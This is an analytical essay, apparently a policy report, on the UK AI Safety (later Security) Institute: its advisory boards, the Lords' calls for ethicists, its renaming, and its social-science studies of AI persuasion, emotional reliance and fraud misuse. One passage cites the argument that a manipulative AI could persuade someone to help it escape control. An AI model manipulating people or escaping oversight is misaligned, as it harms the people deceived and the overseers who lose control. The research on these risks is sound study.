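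The hardest objection to answer is that human studies are too slow. In the biology trial, the sessions alone took eight weeks, and two new models came out before they ended. Hong and colleagues published almost six months after the last session. No company will hold back a release that long for a result that might be inconclusive, and no government body in Britain has the power to make one wait.

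A testing body could use slow laboratory trials to check its faster benchmarks. Suppose it tests three models of different ability both ways. If novices in the trial get further with the models that score higher on the benchmark, officials have some reason to trust the benchmark for the next model. If the novices do equally well with all three, the benchmark is a poor guide to danger and the staff should stop presenting it as one. Counting the steps each person completes, as Hong and colleagues did, gives more information than counting the few who finish, so these trials might not have to be enormous.

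This would still be expensive, and one trial gives only one point on the line. The relationship could also change as people get better at using AI or as models gain new ways of helping, such as watching a novice's hands through a camera, so the body would have to repeat the trial every year or two. Between trials, its staff would judge new models by a benchmark they had checked against older ones, and their reports to ministers should give the date of the last check.

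## Was the first British team too narrow?

Ian Hogarth heard this complaint 11 weeks into the job, when he gave evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September 2023. He appeared alongside Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge machine learning professor, and Jean Innes, who was about to take over the Alan Turing Institute. Hogarth had published the names of the taskforce's seven advisory board members five days earlier, and Baroness Harding, a former head of the telecoms company TalkTalk and of NHS Test and Trace, had noticed gaps in the list.

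### The exchange with Baroness Harding

Innes had reminded the committee of the Warnock report, which prepared the way for Britain's 1990 law on embryo research. Hogarth cited it as an example of what a country can do when its government and universities understand a technology. Harding replied that Mary Warnock was a philosopher, not a biologist, while his board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She asked how the taskforce would protect vulnerable people in everyday life, or whether it was concerned only with national security.

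Hogarth asked for patience and promised to announce more board members. He said security was urgent because people were giving briefings about potentially serious increases in risk. He cited the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, which he said had caused £90 million of damage and shut down processes at more than 80 NHS trusts. He also pointed to Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP on his board, who could represent the front-line experience of seeing patients who had diagnosed themselves with ChatGPT. Harding accepted this as an answer but suggested that Hogarth reflect on "the broader sociocultural challenges".

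She returned to the subject after Hogarth explained that he was spending the money mainly on AI researchers. She said that great innovations happen where disciplines meet, and that he seemed to be building "a single-discipline task force". Hogarth replied that he was bringing AI researchers together with the state's security experts, who had not worked with them before, and that this was only a first step. He said his start-up experience had taught him to concentrate on a few things, and the Bletchley Park summit was seven weeks away.

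"Single-discipline" was a little unfair, because the Frontier AI Taskforce had already announced that Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang would join on secondment to develop social evaluations. They were better evidence of breadth than a GP who attended board meetings, but Hogarth didn't mention them in his reply to Harding.

He was right that security is a second discipline. The director of GCHQ knows how hostile states behave, which few machine learning researchers do. But the board's three security officials and two AI researchers were mostly there to apply their different expertise to the same dangers, such as hacking and biological attack. A social scientist might have asked about users with no hostile intent, such as a teenager who takes a chatbot's advice. The board did have some of this knowledge, because one of the officials, Matt Collins, had worked on online harms earlier in his career.

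The WannaCry example supports Hogarth's point about urgency and Harding's about expertise. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many NHS organisations had not installed it, so the damage depended on how hospitals managed their computers as well as on the software. Anyone predicting the harm from an AI-assisted attack would want to know about both.

Stokes-Lampard could give the board useful information about how patients use chatbots, but a senior doctor is neither an ethicist nor a representative of civil society. The board was still unfinished in September, so Hogarth deserved the benefit of the doubt then. He deserved less of it after his October and February progress reports, which announced new researchers and partners but no new board members.

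Hogarth's argument about focus is convincing for the research team. He had ten researchers and needed something to show foreign governments by 1 November, so a broad programme would probably have produced very little. The argument is much weaker for the advisory board. Advisers attend occasional meetings and don't take up researchers' posts, so he could have added a philosopher or someone from a charity without delaying any tests.

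Lawrence supported the taskforce but shared some of Harding's concern. He told the peers it was "always important to have 'socio' in front of 'technical'". He also asked why Britain wasn't doing the security work in the Ministry of Defence, since the United States had put its recent task force under its defence department. This is a reasonable challenge to a narrow team in a science ministry, though civilian researchers and AI companies may be more willing to work with a science department. Hogarth did not make this argument in his exchange with Harding.

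### Two older boards close

While Hogarth was setting up his board, the government was closing two others with broader remits. The AI Council, a committee of independent experts, had advised on AI policy since 2019, including data ethics and skills. According to the government's *AI Council* page, it last met on 21 June 2023, three days after ministers announced Hogarth's appointment. In July DSIT said the members' terms were ending and that it was setting up a wider group of expert advisers.

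By 26 October, the department had been without the council for four months and the replacement had still not been set up. In a written answer to an MP that day, *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, the minister, Scully (2023), said the new group's purpose was to "expand the diversity of input on policy issues".

The other board advised the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit that worked on issues such as bias in algorithms and how open public bodies are about using them. The board closed on 9 September, three days before the Lords hearing. Lawrence, its former interim chair, was next to Hogarth at the hearing as Hogarth defended his own board.

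The evidence suggests that ministers let the board members' terms expire and chose not to appoint successors, which is milder than the sacking described in The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. Camrose (2023), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, told the Lords that the members had fixed terms ending that month, and the centre itself carried on. But ministers handled the board's closure clumsily. One former member told The Record that they had expected the board to continue, until officials told them otherwise in about August. Lawrence said nobody had discussed the decision with him beforehand.

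Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, later told the Lords that the government had closed both boards to gain agility, not because it had lost interest in responsible innovation. A pool of experts can be more agile than a board because officials who need advice on medical chatbots, for example, can consult only the people who know about them.

The drawback is that officials decide when to call and what to ask. A standing board can raise a problem that nobody has asked about, which an expert consulted about one project would seldom have the chance to do. The CDEI board did so at its last meeting. CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* (2023) record members warning that "AI safety" was an ambiguous term. Staff explained that for the taskforce and the summit it meant long-term frontier risks. Members also worried that the rush of work for both would take people away from algorithmic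 transparency.

The members had also come through the normal public appointments process, and the centre published their minutes, so outsiders could see who was advising and roughly what they had said. The members included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, so they weren't all critics of the industry.

Ministers could have kept a small independent board to challenge them and used the pool for specialist questions. Closing both boards in the same summer left few formal roles for the kind of adviser Harding was asking about. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who had sat on the AI Council, later told the Lords that she no longer had an official role and followed the government's work mainly through the press. She could not say whether Britain still had a functioning AI strategy.

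### Did other subjects follow?

Harding asked Hogarth whether the taskforce would only reduce risks or would also pursue AI's benefits. Hogarth replied that he faced "a sequencing challenge", and said the taskforce would deal with national security first and could then think properly about the opportunities. His reply is easy to misread as a promise to hire other kinds of expert later.

The taskforce never reached that later stage. When it became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, its work on AI in public services and on strengthening British capabilities stayed in DSIT. The split was probably sensible, because a body that promotes AI may be tempted to test it too leniently. But it shows the weakness of promising to do something later, since ministers can reorganise the body before the work begins.

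The Frontier AI Taskforce soon brought in other disciplines. On 30 October it announced that Rumman Chowdhury would work on its safety infrastructure and on evaluating AI's effects on society. She ran the non-profit Humane Intelligence and had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team. That summer she had also led efforts for the largest public red-teaming event for generative AI. She had sat on the CDEI board until it closed seven weeks earlier, so the taskforce regained some of the expertise the government had just let go. Two days after the announcement, societal harm was one of the four subjects the taskforce demonstrated at the summit.

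The arrangement lasted 14 weeks at most. In February 2024 Hogarth reported that he and Chowdhury had agreed to "find other ways of collaborating on our shared objectives". He wrote that this was partly so she could continue to focus on her other projects, and he thanked her for her support and advice. He gave no further reason and did not describe what she had worked on. He also recalled announcing her as a research director, although she did not have that title in the October report.

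Hogarth still attended to other subjects after the summit. In the same February report, less than five months after the hearing, he named Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, as research director for societal impacts. Societal impacts also became one of the institute's four areas of testing, alongside misuse, autonomous systems and safeguards.

Summerfield's appointment answers only part of Harding's complaint. As a cognitive neuroscientist, he knows how to run careful experiments on people, but he is not an ethicist. He also already had ties to the AI industry, having collaborated with DeepMind since it was a small start-up. Harding had also asked for someone from civil society, and appointing a professor doesn't meet that request.

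Another drawback of hiring in sequence is that early recruits choose the methods that later ones inherit. By the time Hogarth announced Summerfield's appointment, the institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before their release. I doubt this did much lasting damage, since a research director with his own team can start new work. An adviser arriving then would have had more trouble changing anything.

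### What the Lords asked for, and what they got

The Communications and Digital Committee published its report on 2 February 2024, three days before Hogarth announced Summerfield's appointment. The report concluded that the government was moving "too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". Much of this complaint concerned business rather than ethics. Members feared that Britain would miss commercial opportunities and come to depend on a few foreign technology companies. They also thought a country without a strong AI industry would struggle to keep its safety experts.

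The government had said that its work was more balanced than it sounded. Dame Angela McLean, its chief scientific adviser, said that only the public rhetoric had changed. The committee found some projects that supported her claim, including the CDEI's £400,000 competition for ways to reduce bias in AI. But the institute expected about £400 million by the end of the decade, a thousand times as much. The two sums cover different periods, and the government also spent money on fairness outside the competition, but a project of that size is weak evidence of balance.

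Paragraph 82 of the report came closest to Harding's point. Donelan, the UK Secretary of State, replied on 17 April in *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024).

| The committee's request | The reply in the passage on the institute |
|---|---|
| A "balanced cadre of advisers" to the institute with expertise beyond security | Agreed that it needed a diverse range of skills and people, but promised no advisers |
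| Ethicists among the advisers | Mentioned existing partnerships with ethicists |
| Social scientists among the advisers | Promised to appoint "a diverse range of sociotechnical experts" |
| More secondments from industry, academia and civil society | No specific commitment |

The institute did promise to bring in sociotechnical experts, but it gave no number or date and did not say whether they would be staff or advisers. The difference matters because an outside adviser with a university job can more freely tell the institute's managers that they are testing the wrong thing than an employee who answers to them. The institute could also have kept its promise by hiring several experimental psychologists and no ethicists.

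Donelan also mentioned the institute's 168 years of combined frontier AI experience, but that figure leaves out the kinds of expertise the peers had asked for.

For ethics, she referred the Lords to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, the renamed CDEI, which brought together specialists from several backgrounds. The government had closed the unit's advisory board seven months earlier. The unit's staff did know the subject, and Marion Oswald, one of the departing board members, had praised them as dedicated and talented in CDEI's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023). But the institute could choose when to consult the unit, which was in the same department, and as far as the reply shows, the unit had no formal duty to challenge the institute's choice of tests.

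The committee did not pursue the matter. When Stowell wrote back in May, she pressed Donelan on copyright, competition and regulatory capture but did not mention the ethicists. In her reply, Donelan described a team of "researchers and engineers with experience from leading AI companies". She mentioned the institute's work on "sociotechnical infrastructure" but said nothing about advisers from ethics or social science.

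The government does not appear to have publicly announced the appointment of the advisers the committee had asked for. In July 2025 DSIT (2025) sought experts for a different group, the Responsible AI Advisory Panel, and Lawrence is now a member. That panel belongs to the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds and oversees online public services, so it doesn't fulfil the request for advisers to the institute.

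Without such an announcement, it seems that the Lords got some of the staff they wanted but not the outside challenge. The institute may have taken informal advice from ethicists, and if so it could easily name them.

### The case from car safety

Academics outside Parliament made a more thorough argument in the weeks before the summit. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, who studies how people interact with data, objected that the taskforce's first progress report repeatedly asked for technical experts. They agreed that the government needed a great deal of technical knowledge, but worried that it would treat safety as a purely technical problem.

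Vallor and Luger cited design failures in other technologies. Car engineers assumed that seatbelts and crash-test dummies based on the average man would protect everyone, and women were more likely to die as a result. The designers of pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, did not make sure they worked accurately on darker skin. During the pandemic, the devices often missed dangerously low oxygen levels in some of the patients most at risk.

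These examples show experts overlooking the people who use a product, but they are a weaker argument for hiring philosophers. An engineer could have fixed the crash tests by using a dummy with a woman's proportions, and a statistician could have insisted on testing the oximeters on a wider range of patients. The lesson for a testing body is to recruit varied volunteers and check whether the results differ between groups. It needs someone with the authority to insist on this, but that person could come from any of several fields.

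Vallor and Luger make a stronger case for ethicists when they discuss the summit's aims. One aim was to stop people using AI to cause "significant harm", and another was to keep AI systems in line with "our values and intentions". They asked which technical experts had the training to decide what harm counts as significant, or whose values "our" refers to. A chemist can estimate how many people a poison would kill, but she has no special authority to decide whether the government should spend its next £1 million addressing that risk or addressing a chatbot that gives disabled people worse advice. An ethicist could point out that this is a choice, though ministers have to make it.

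Vallor and Luger described the taskforce's plans selectively, omitting the two secondments for social evaluations announced in the progress report they criticised. They also described frontier AI as a speculative, long-term concern, which now looks mistaken given how soon models succeeded on the institute's cyber ranges.

Others suspected that the companies had too much influence over the choice of risks. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit that promotes wider access to data, told the Communications and Digital Committee that big technology firms had largely shaped the summit's narrow agenda. A board with one or two independent critics could have answered that suspicion better, whether or not it was fair.

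### The Alan Turing Institute as a counterexample

Vallor and Luger named the Alan Turing Institute as an example of an organisation that draws on a wide range of expertise. The institute's critics say it was strong in ethics but missed the rise of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. If they are right, a government could assemble all the disciplines Harding wanted and still miss the most important change in the field.

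Other government advisers took an early interest in the technology. Lawrence told the Lords that he had first tried to give advice on this area the previous September, apparently September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. The AI Council also drafted a memo on large language models in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The memo was a quick reaction rather than a prediction, but it suggests that ministers had people to ask. Neither example shows whether the Turing gave ministers any warning.

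The Turing's defenders can point to the cost of large language models. Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI told the Lords that GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to train and develop, nearly as much as the taskforce's entire start-up fund. The committee heard that computing costs were putting research on such models increasingly out of universities' reach. Innes said that most of the leading work was now done in industrial laboratories, and that Britain could not go on doing "what we have always done". She had not yet started as chief executive, so she was not defending her own record.

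I think this is a good excuse for not building a rival to GPT-4 but a poor one for failing to warn ministers, if the Turing did fail to warn them. Researchers could read about these models and use some of them without a supercomputer. Innes herself told the Lords that the models had been "current in the research community for some time", and a national institute might have been expected to tell ministers so.

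Even so, the criticism doesn't show that ethics was to blame. The critics would need evidence that the Turing turned down work on language models to pay for ethics, or that its ethicists steered it away from the subject. It could just as well have backed the wrong technical research. Its ethics work was also of some practical use. Innes described guidance on explaining AI decisions, which the Turing produced with the Information Commissioner and many organisations had downloaded.

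The Turing's experience is a good reason for a new testing body to start by hiring people who have worked on frontier models, as Hogarth did, but it does not justify leaving everyone else until later. One social scientist alongside his first ten researchers would have made up 9 per cent of the team, far too little to turn it into an institute that specialises in ethics.

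## What have social scientists done inside the UK institute?

In April 2024 Michelle Donelan promised to appoint "a diverse range of sociotechnical experts" to the UK institute, where Chris Summerfield already led research on societal impacts. Gausen (2025), one of the institute's researchers, reports in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that by December 2025 it had studied nearly 100,000 people interacting with AI systems. The institute had clearly hired social scientists, but its vacancies suggest that it mostly wanted one kind.

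### What the vacancies asked for

Two undated advertisements from before February 2025 describe the early posts. In one, the AI Safety Institute sought a *Research Scientist for Computational Social Science* with experience of laboratory experiments, randomised trials, natural experiments (in which chance or a policy change creates comparable groups) or large-scale data analysis, and "ideally, all of the above". Candidates also needed strong coding skills and advanced statistics. The person hired might design a survey or persuade an outside company to share its data.

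The AI Safety Institute advertised for a *Research Scientist for Behavioural Science and AI Research* to study whether talking to a model changes people's mood, anxiety or belief in fake news, and how far AI helps people in dangerous fields such as biosecurity. Applicants had to know how to recruit volunteers online, and the person hired would sometimes retrain a model.

Both advertisements required an understanding of ethics, but only of research ethics and data protection, which concern the proper treatment of volunteers. Baroness Harding had asked for an ethicist, who would also question which harms the institute chose to measure. Neither advertisement mentioned interviewing, observing people at work or consulting affected groups. Both listed "building rapport with people from diverse backgrounds", but as an example of teamwork.

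In 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised for engineers on its Societal Impacts team with skills in machine learning and web development, and listed a specialism in a field such as political science, economics or criminology as desirable. That is reasonable for an engineer, since the team needs someone to build the website where volunteers talk to a chatbot. But an anthropologist who doesn't write code would have found little to apply for in these three advertisements.

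### The change of name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, by then the Secretary of State, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. It also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

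Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the staff had "always focussed on". He said other parts of his department dealt with bias, through work on AI assurance and the £400,000 Fairness Innovation Challenge. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) added that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, but he gave no evidence for this.

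"Always" is hard to reconcile with the institute's founding paper, which listed bias among the harms the institute would study. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* also mentions Rishi Sunak's promise that the institute would study the whole range of dangers, from bias and misinformation to the most extreme.

Kyle's claim about what the staff were doing was better supported. A Societal Impacts job advert, which a jobs site had copied by February 2025, listed four core topics: crime, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and malicious social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or secrets). The advert still used the institute's old name, the AI Safety Institute, and did not list bias, so the narrowing had probably begun before Kyle announced it.

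Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from the remit. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and asked whether anyone still planned to deal with such harms. Kyle's answer was incomplete because he did not say that either programme he named would test frontier models. A hospital or bank can check its own system for bias, but many products may depend on one frontier model, and a single test before release could find a fault that each product's maker would otherwise have to discover separately.

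Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He feared that the largest internet platforms would end up deciding what data is used to train models. Even before the renaming, the institute had no power over training data, though it could have published evidence about the results.

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, made a different objection through its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who had led Trail of Bits' work on cyber risks for the taskforce in 2023. She welcomed the prospect of the UK institute examining military uses of frontier AI and did not mention bias, but warned that superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" could result in approval for unready systems. She wanted evaluations insulated from industry partnerships. The government had just given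 grounds for that concern when its press release on the renaming also announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A separate unit had negotiated the deal, but the UK institute tests Anthropic's models.

### New names for old teams

By April 2025 the AI Security Institute was advertising posts in Societal Resilience, according to a copy of its listing *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*. The institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published that May, named Societal Resilience, Human Influence and Criminal Misuse as three of its six risk areas.

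The agenda described Societal Resilience as "a new research activity for 2025", but much of the work predated the name. A job advert copied in December 2025, *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards*, repeated the old Societal Impacts topics almost word for word and added overreliance on unreliable systems. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* listed the team's first priorities as fraud, emotional dependence, instability in financial markets and overreliance.

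Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, objected in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that the institute had replaced "societal impacts" with the "obscure" phrase "societal resilience" and had dropped "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability" from its public material. She also thought the new agenda left little room for research on societal resilience and human influence. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute was recruiting under the old name, Societal Impacts, again and had a separate vacancy in Human Influence.

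Summerfield was still a research director that month, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page. In July 2025, almost five months after Kyle announced the criminal misuse team, the institute was still advertising for someone to lead it, UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported.

The institute does not appear to have published the size of any of these teams. Twelve people affiliated with the institute co-wrote at least one of its 2026 papers on persuasion and fraud. If all 12 did social research, they would make up about an eighth of the roughly 100 technical staff. This estimate is rough because three of the 12 also held Oxford posts and other social researchers may have co-written neither paper.

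### Can AI persuade better than a debating champion?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, volunteers rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. An AI model or a person then tried to persuade them in a text chat. The volunteers were not told which it was, and they rated their agreement again afterwards. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The persuasion chats lasted a median of 14 minutes.

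To find good human persuaders, the researchers held a four-round tournament for 1,154 members of an online research panel and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

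| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random panel members | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

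The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and volunteers were hardly more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false. This part of the evidence is weaker because it compares 13 group averages and because the speed limit changed the length, pace and content of the replies at the same time. A speed limit would also be only a partial safeguard, since the slowed AI still persuaded people about as well as the coached debaters did.

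In the fourth experiment, volunteers received £1 and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. People who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore call the AI more than three times as effective, though an earlier version of the paper said nearly three times.

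This ratio compares the increases in giving, not the total gifts. If the control group had given 30p on average, the totals would have been about 51p with the AI and 37p with the canvassers, so the AI would have raised only 40 per cent more money. The ratio is also imprecise, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie between 1.5p and 11.6p. The 14.7p gap between the AI and the canvassers is more reliable, with a range of 11.3p to 18.1p.

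Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and just over two-thirds of the people from the first three experiments answered. A median of ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. If voters respond the same way, a chatbot would be a greater concern in the last week of a campaign than a year before polling day.

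The volunteers had chosen to take part in online research and were talking to strangers. Canvassers might do better face to face, and a friend might do better in any medium. People may also give up £1 more easily than £100 or a vote.

An earlier study by the same team, published in *Science* in December 2025, had 77,000 participants. Gausen reports that extra training could make small, openly available models as persuasive as the leading ones. Safeguards on a few large companies' products would therefore not be enough to contain this ability.

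### Emotional reliance

Hannah Kirk led the institute's main trial on human-AI relationships, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). A steering vector is an adjustment to a model's internal calculations that strengthens or weakens one trait. Kirk's team used one to vary, across five settings, how strongly the AI encouraged people to treat it as a companion. Commercial chatbots differ in many ways at once, so comparing them would not have isolated this trait.

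About 1,500 people took part in a single-exposure study and about 2,000 in a month-long study with repeated exposure. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings, to emotional or political conversations, and to an AI with or without memory of earlier chats. According to Gausen, people sought more AI companionship over time even as they enjoyed it less. They grew most attached to a moderately companionable AI. Emotional conversations lifted their mood at first but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit.

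Although a month is long for an experiment, relationships can last much longer, and lonely people who seek out an AI companion may react differently from people assigned to one. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. That figure indicates how many people such effects might reach, but it doesn't measure how many depend on AI.

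### Fraud

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) is the institute's most detailed public work on crime since its renaming. The researchers tested 14 models on romance scams, identity theft and CEO impersonation. Each test used 12 fixed prompts that followed a crime from planning to avoiding detection and reaching more victims. Police and policy officials checked that the scenarios were realistic. Another AI model graded the answers, after the researchers had compared its marks with those of human experts.

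Across 20,088 evaluations, 88.5 per cent of the responses were refusals or contained only generic information. Another 5.6 per cent included material a criminal could use immediately or something more advanced, but this share rose to 22.5 per cent for models altered to remove their safety training. Innocent-sounding questions got more help than open requests for criminal advice.

Mai and colleagues did not use human participants, so their work does not directly measure uplift. The research agenda had proposed comparing people who used AI with people who used internet search, but in the published study experts estimated what a web search would provide. A real fraudster would also adapt his questions to the answers and might try harder to defeat the safeguards.

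The tests covered only text, although the AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* had already identified realistic audio and video as a growing concern. The researchers describe consulting officials but not victims, who could have said which messages they had trusted.

### Did the research change anything?

The persuasion trials depended heavily on social scientists. An engineer could have built the chat platform, but the result would have meant little without the control group, the search for strong human opponents and the follow-up. Kirk's trial needed both engineers and psychologists, because it involved adjusting a model's internal calculations and measuring attachment, and neither group would normally know how to do both. The fraud study relied more on the police and statisticians, and a technical team with good advisers could probably have carried it out.

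The institute does not appear to have credited any of these studies with changing a law or a product, though ministers may have acted on private advice. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a paper by other researchers, thanks Kirk, Summerfield and their colleague Andrew Strait for discussion and feedback, but does not say what changed as a result. In 2026 the institute agreed to work with Microsoft on societal resilience and with the voice company ElevenLabs on the social effects of artificial voices.

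The technical teams can influence companies more easily. For example, they tested early versions of Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests, and a company has a strong reason to repair a filter that testers have broken. Companies have less reason to act on Kirk's findings, because making a chatbot less companionable may lose them customers, and the institute can't compel them to act.

In an earlier survey of over 1,000 people, the institute found that most British respondents wanted AI to disclose that it is not human. In June 2026 its Human Influence team released RealityTest, which checks in five languages whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. Developers could run the test themselves before every release, so it may have more effect than a month-long trial, which would be impractical to repeat that often.

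### What stopped, what continued and what never began

| Subject | Before February 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and unequal outcomes | Bias named in the founding paper | Outside the institute's focus |
| Crime | A Societal Impacts topic | A team of its own and a fraud study |
| Persuasion and trust in information | A Societal Impacts topic | Human Influence team and very large trials |
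| Psychological wellbeing | A Societal Impacts topic | A month-long trial of emotional reliance |
| Interviews and field observation | Not requested in the two early vacancies | Planned in May 2025, with little published |

The renaming ended a commitment on bias, but it is less clear whether it also ended a research programme. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists its blog posts since February 2024, and no title from before the renaming mentions bias, though a general post about early demonstrations could have covered it.

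Staff can still look for unequal effects within the subjects they are allowed to study. Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI's lead over human persuaders in 49 subgroups of volunteers and found it statistically significant in 45. But a researcher who wanted to know whether a model gives worse advice to disabled people would have trouble justifying the project under Kyle's terms.

The institute has produced much less from its planned interviews, case studies and field observation than from its experiments. It published interviews with experts about the obstacles to automating mental work, and it analysed 177,000 tools built for AI agents. Neither would explain why a nurse trusts a chatbot's advice or what she does when it is wrong. As of 26 October 2026, the institute's list of posts included no obvious field study. Outside researchers may fill some of the gap. In October 2024 the institute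 opened grants of up to £200,000 to academics, companies and civil society, and it announced 20 awards the following April.

The institute included social science, but its scope was narrowed, partly for security reasons. Gausen justifies research on influence partly by arguing that an AI that can manipulate people might persuade someone to help it escape control, and the work on fraud fits Kyle's remit directly. But security doesn't explain the trial of emotional reliance, or a 2026 pilot on how much AI raises productivity in ordinary office tasks.

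The institute's preference for certain methods explains the rest better. It has favoured questions it can answer with a randomised trial or a large dataset, and it advertised for people with those skills. I think this was a sensible way to start, because such studies give ministers numbers they can compare across models. But it only partly fulfils Donelan's promise of a diverse range of experts, since the institute advertised for people with rather similar training.

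## How do diversity commitments work when few people have the skills?

In the government's April 2024 reply to the Lords, Donelan also wrote that the AI Safety Institute was committed to diversity and inclusion, and that this was "reflected in our hiring practices to help attract a diverse workforce". She set no target and did not describe the practices, so nobody outside the institute could check whether it kept this commitment.

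Donelan also used "diverse" in different senses in the same passage. When she said the institute's 30 technical experts had "a diverse set of skills and expertise", she was describing their training. An institute that hired a biologist, a hacker and a statistician, all white men from wealthy families, would widen its range of skills but would not have what most people would take her to mean by a diverse workforce.

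### Three kinds of diversity

Disciplinary diversity means staff trained in different fields. Demographic diversity means staff who differ in sex, ethnicity, class background, disability and similar characteristics. Viewpoint diversity means staff with different beliefs about the subject, such as which AI risks are serious and how far to trust AI companies.

Demographic diversity doesn't guarantee a range of expertise or opinion. Five women and five men from six ethnic groups could all have doctorates in machine learning and agree that human extinction is the most important risk. Ten men of the same age and background could have a wider range if they included a lawyer, an economist and a virologist who agreed on almost nothing.

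The Frontier AI Taskforce used "diversity" in yet another sense in September 2023, when Hogarth praised an effort to "expand the diversity of people inside government to include more AI researchers". This made sense for the department, which had recently employed only one AI researcher. Within the taskforce, however, each additional AI researcher made the team more uniform. Hogarth named five organisations where his recruits had worked, and three of them (Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI) specialise in AI safety. The recruits had probably heard many of the same arguments, though they did not necessarily agree with one another.

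### Appointment on merit

The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires departments to select civil servants "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". The main exceptions are some senior diplomats, ministers' special advisers and any appointments the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator, exempts.

The Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* define each part of the rule. Merit means appointing the best available person judged against published criteria. Fair means assessing candidates without bias, and open means advertising the job publicly so that anyone may apply. A panel of at least two people assesses the candidates, ranks those good enough to appoint and offers the job to the highest-ranked. The department must also advertise in places likely to attract a "strong and diverse field" of applicants. It can therefore pursue diversity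 when it looks for candidates, but must then appoint the best one.

A department that ignores the rule risks having its employment contracts treated as void. According to Old Square Chambers' *Civil service employment contracts void*, a judge did this in a 2017 Employment Appeal Tribunal case about prison teachers whom the government had hired without open competition.

The merit rule allows disciplinary diversity because the employer writes the criteria. If the institute needs someone to observe nurses using a chatbot, it can ask for fieldwork experience, and an anthropologist may then be the best candidate. It has to set this criterion before advertising, because the panel can't add criteria after meeting the candidates.

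Viewpoint diversity is harder to recruit for. The Recruitment Principles forbid panels from treating candidates better or worse because of their activities or affiliations, so a panel can't reject an engineer for attending effective altruism meetings or prefer another because she dismisses concerns about extinction. It can ask every candidate to criticise one of the institute's tests, and then mark their answers. The institute can also look for disagreement outside its staff, which is one reason the Lords' request for independent advisers mattered.

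### Hiring without open competition

The institute has hired many of its best-paid specialists under exceptions to these rules. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request lists 16 appointments by exception in July and August 2024. It adds that many of the department's recent exceptions were for technical staff at the institute, who had skills the civil service lacked.

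Such appointments are unusual across government. They made up 7 per cent of recruits in 2023–24 (6,977 of 98,328), according to the Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024). The Commission's annual report gives about the same proportion for the following year, when departments recruited far fewer people.

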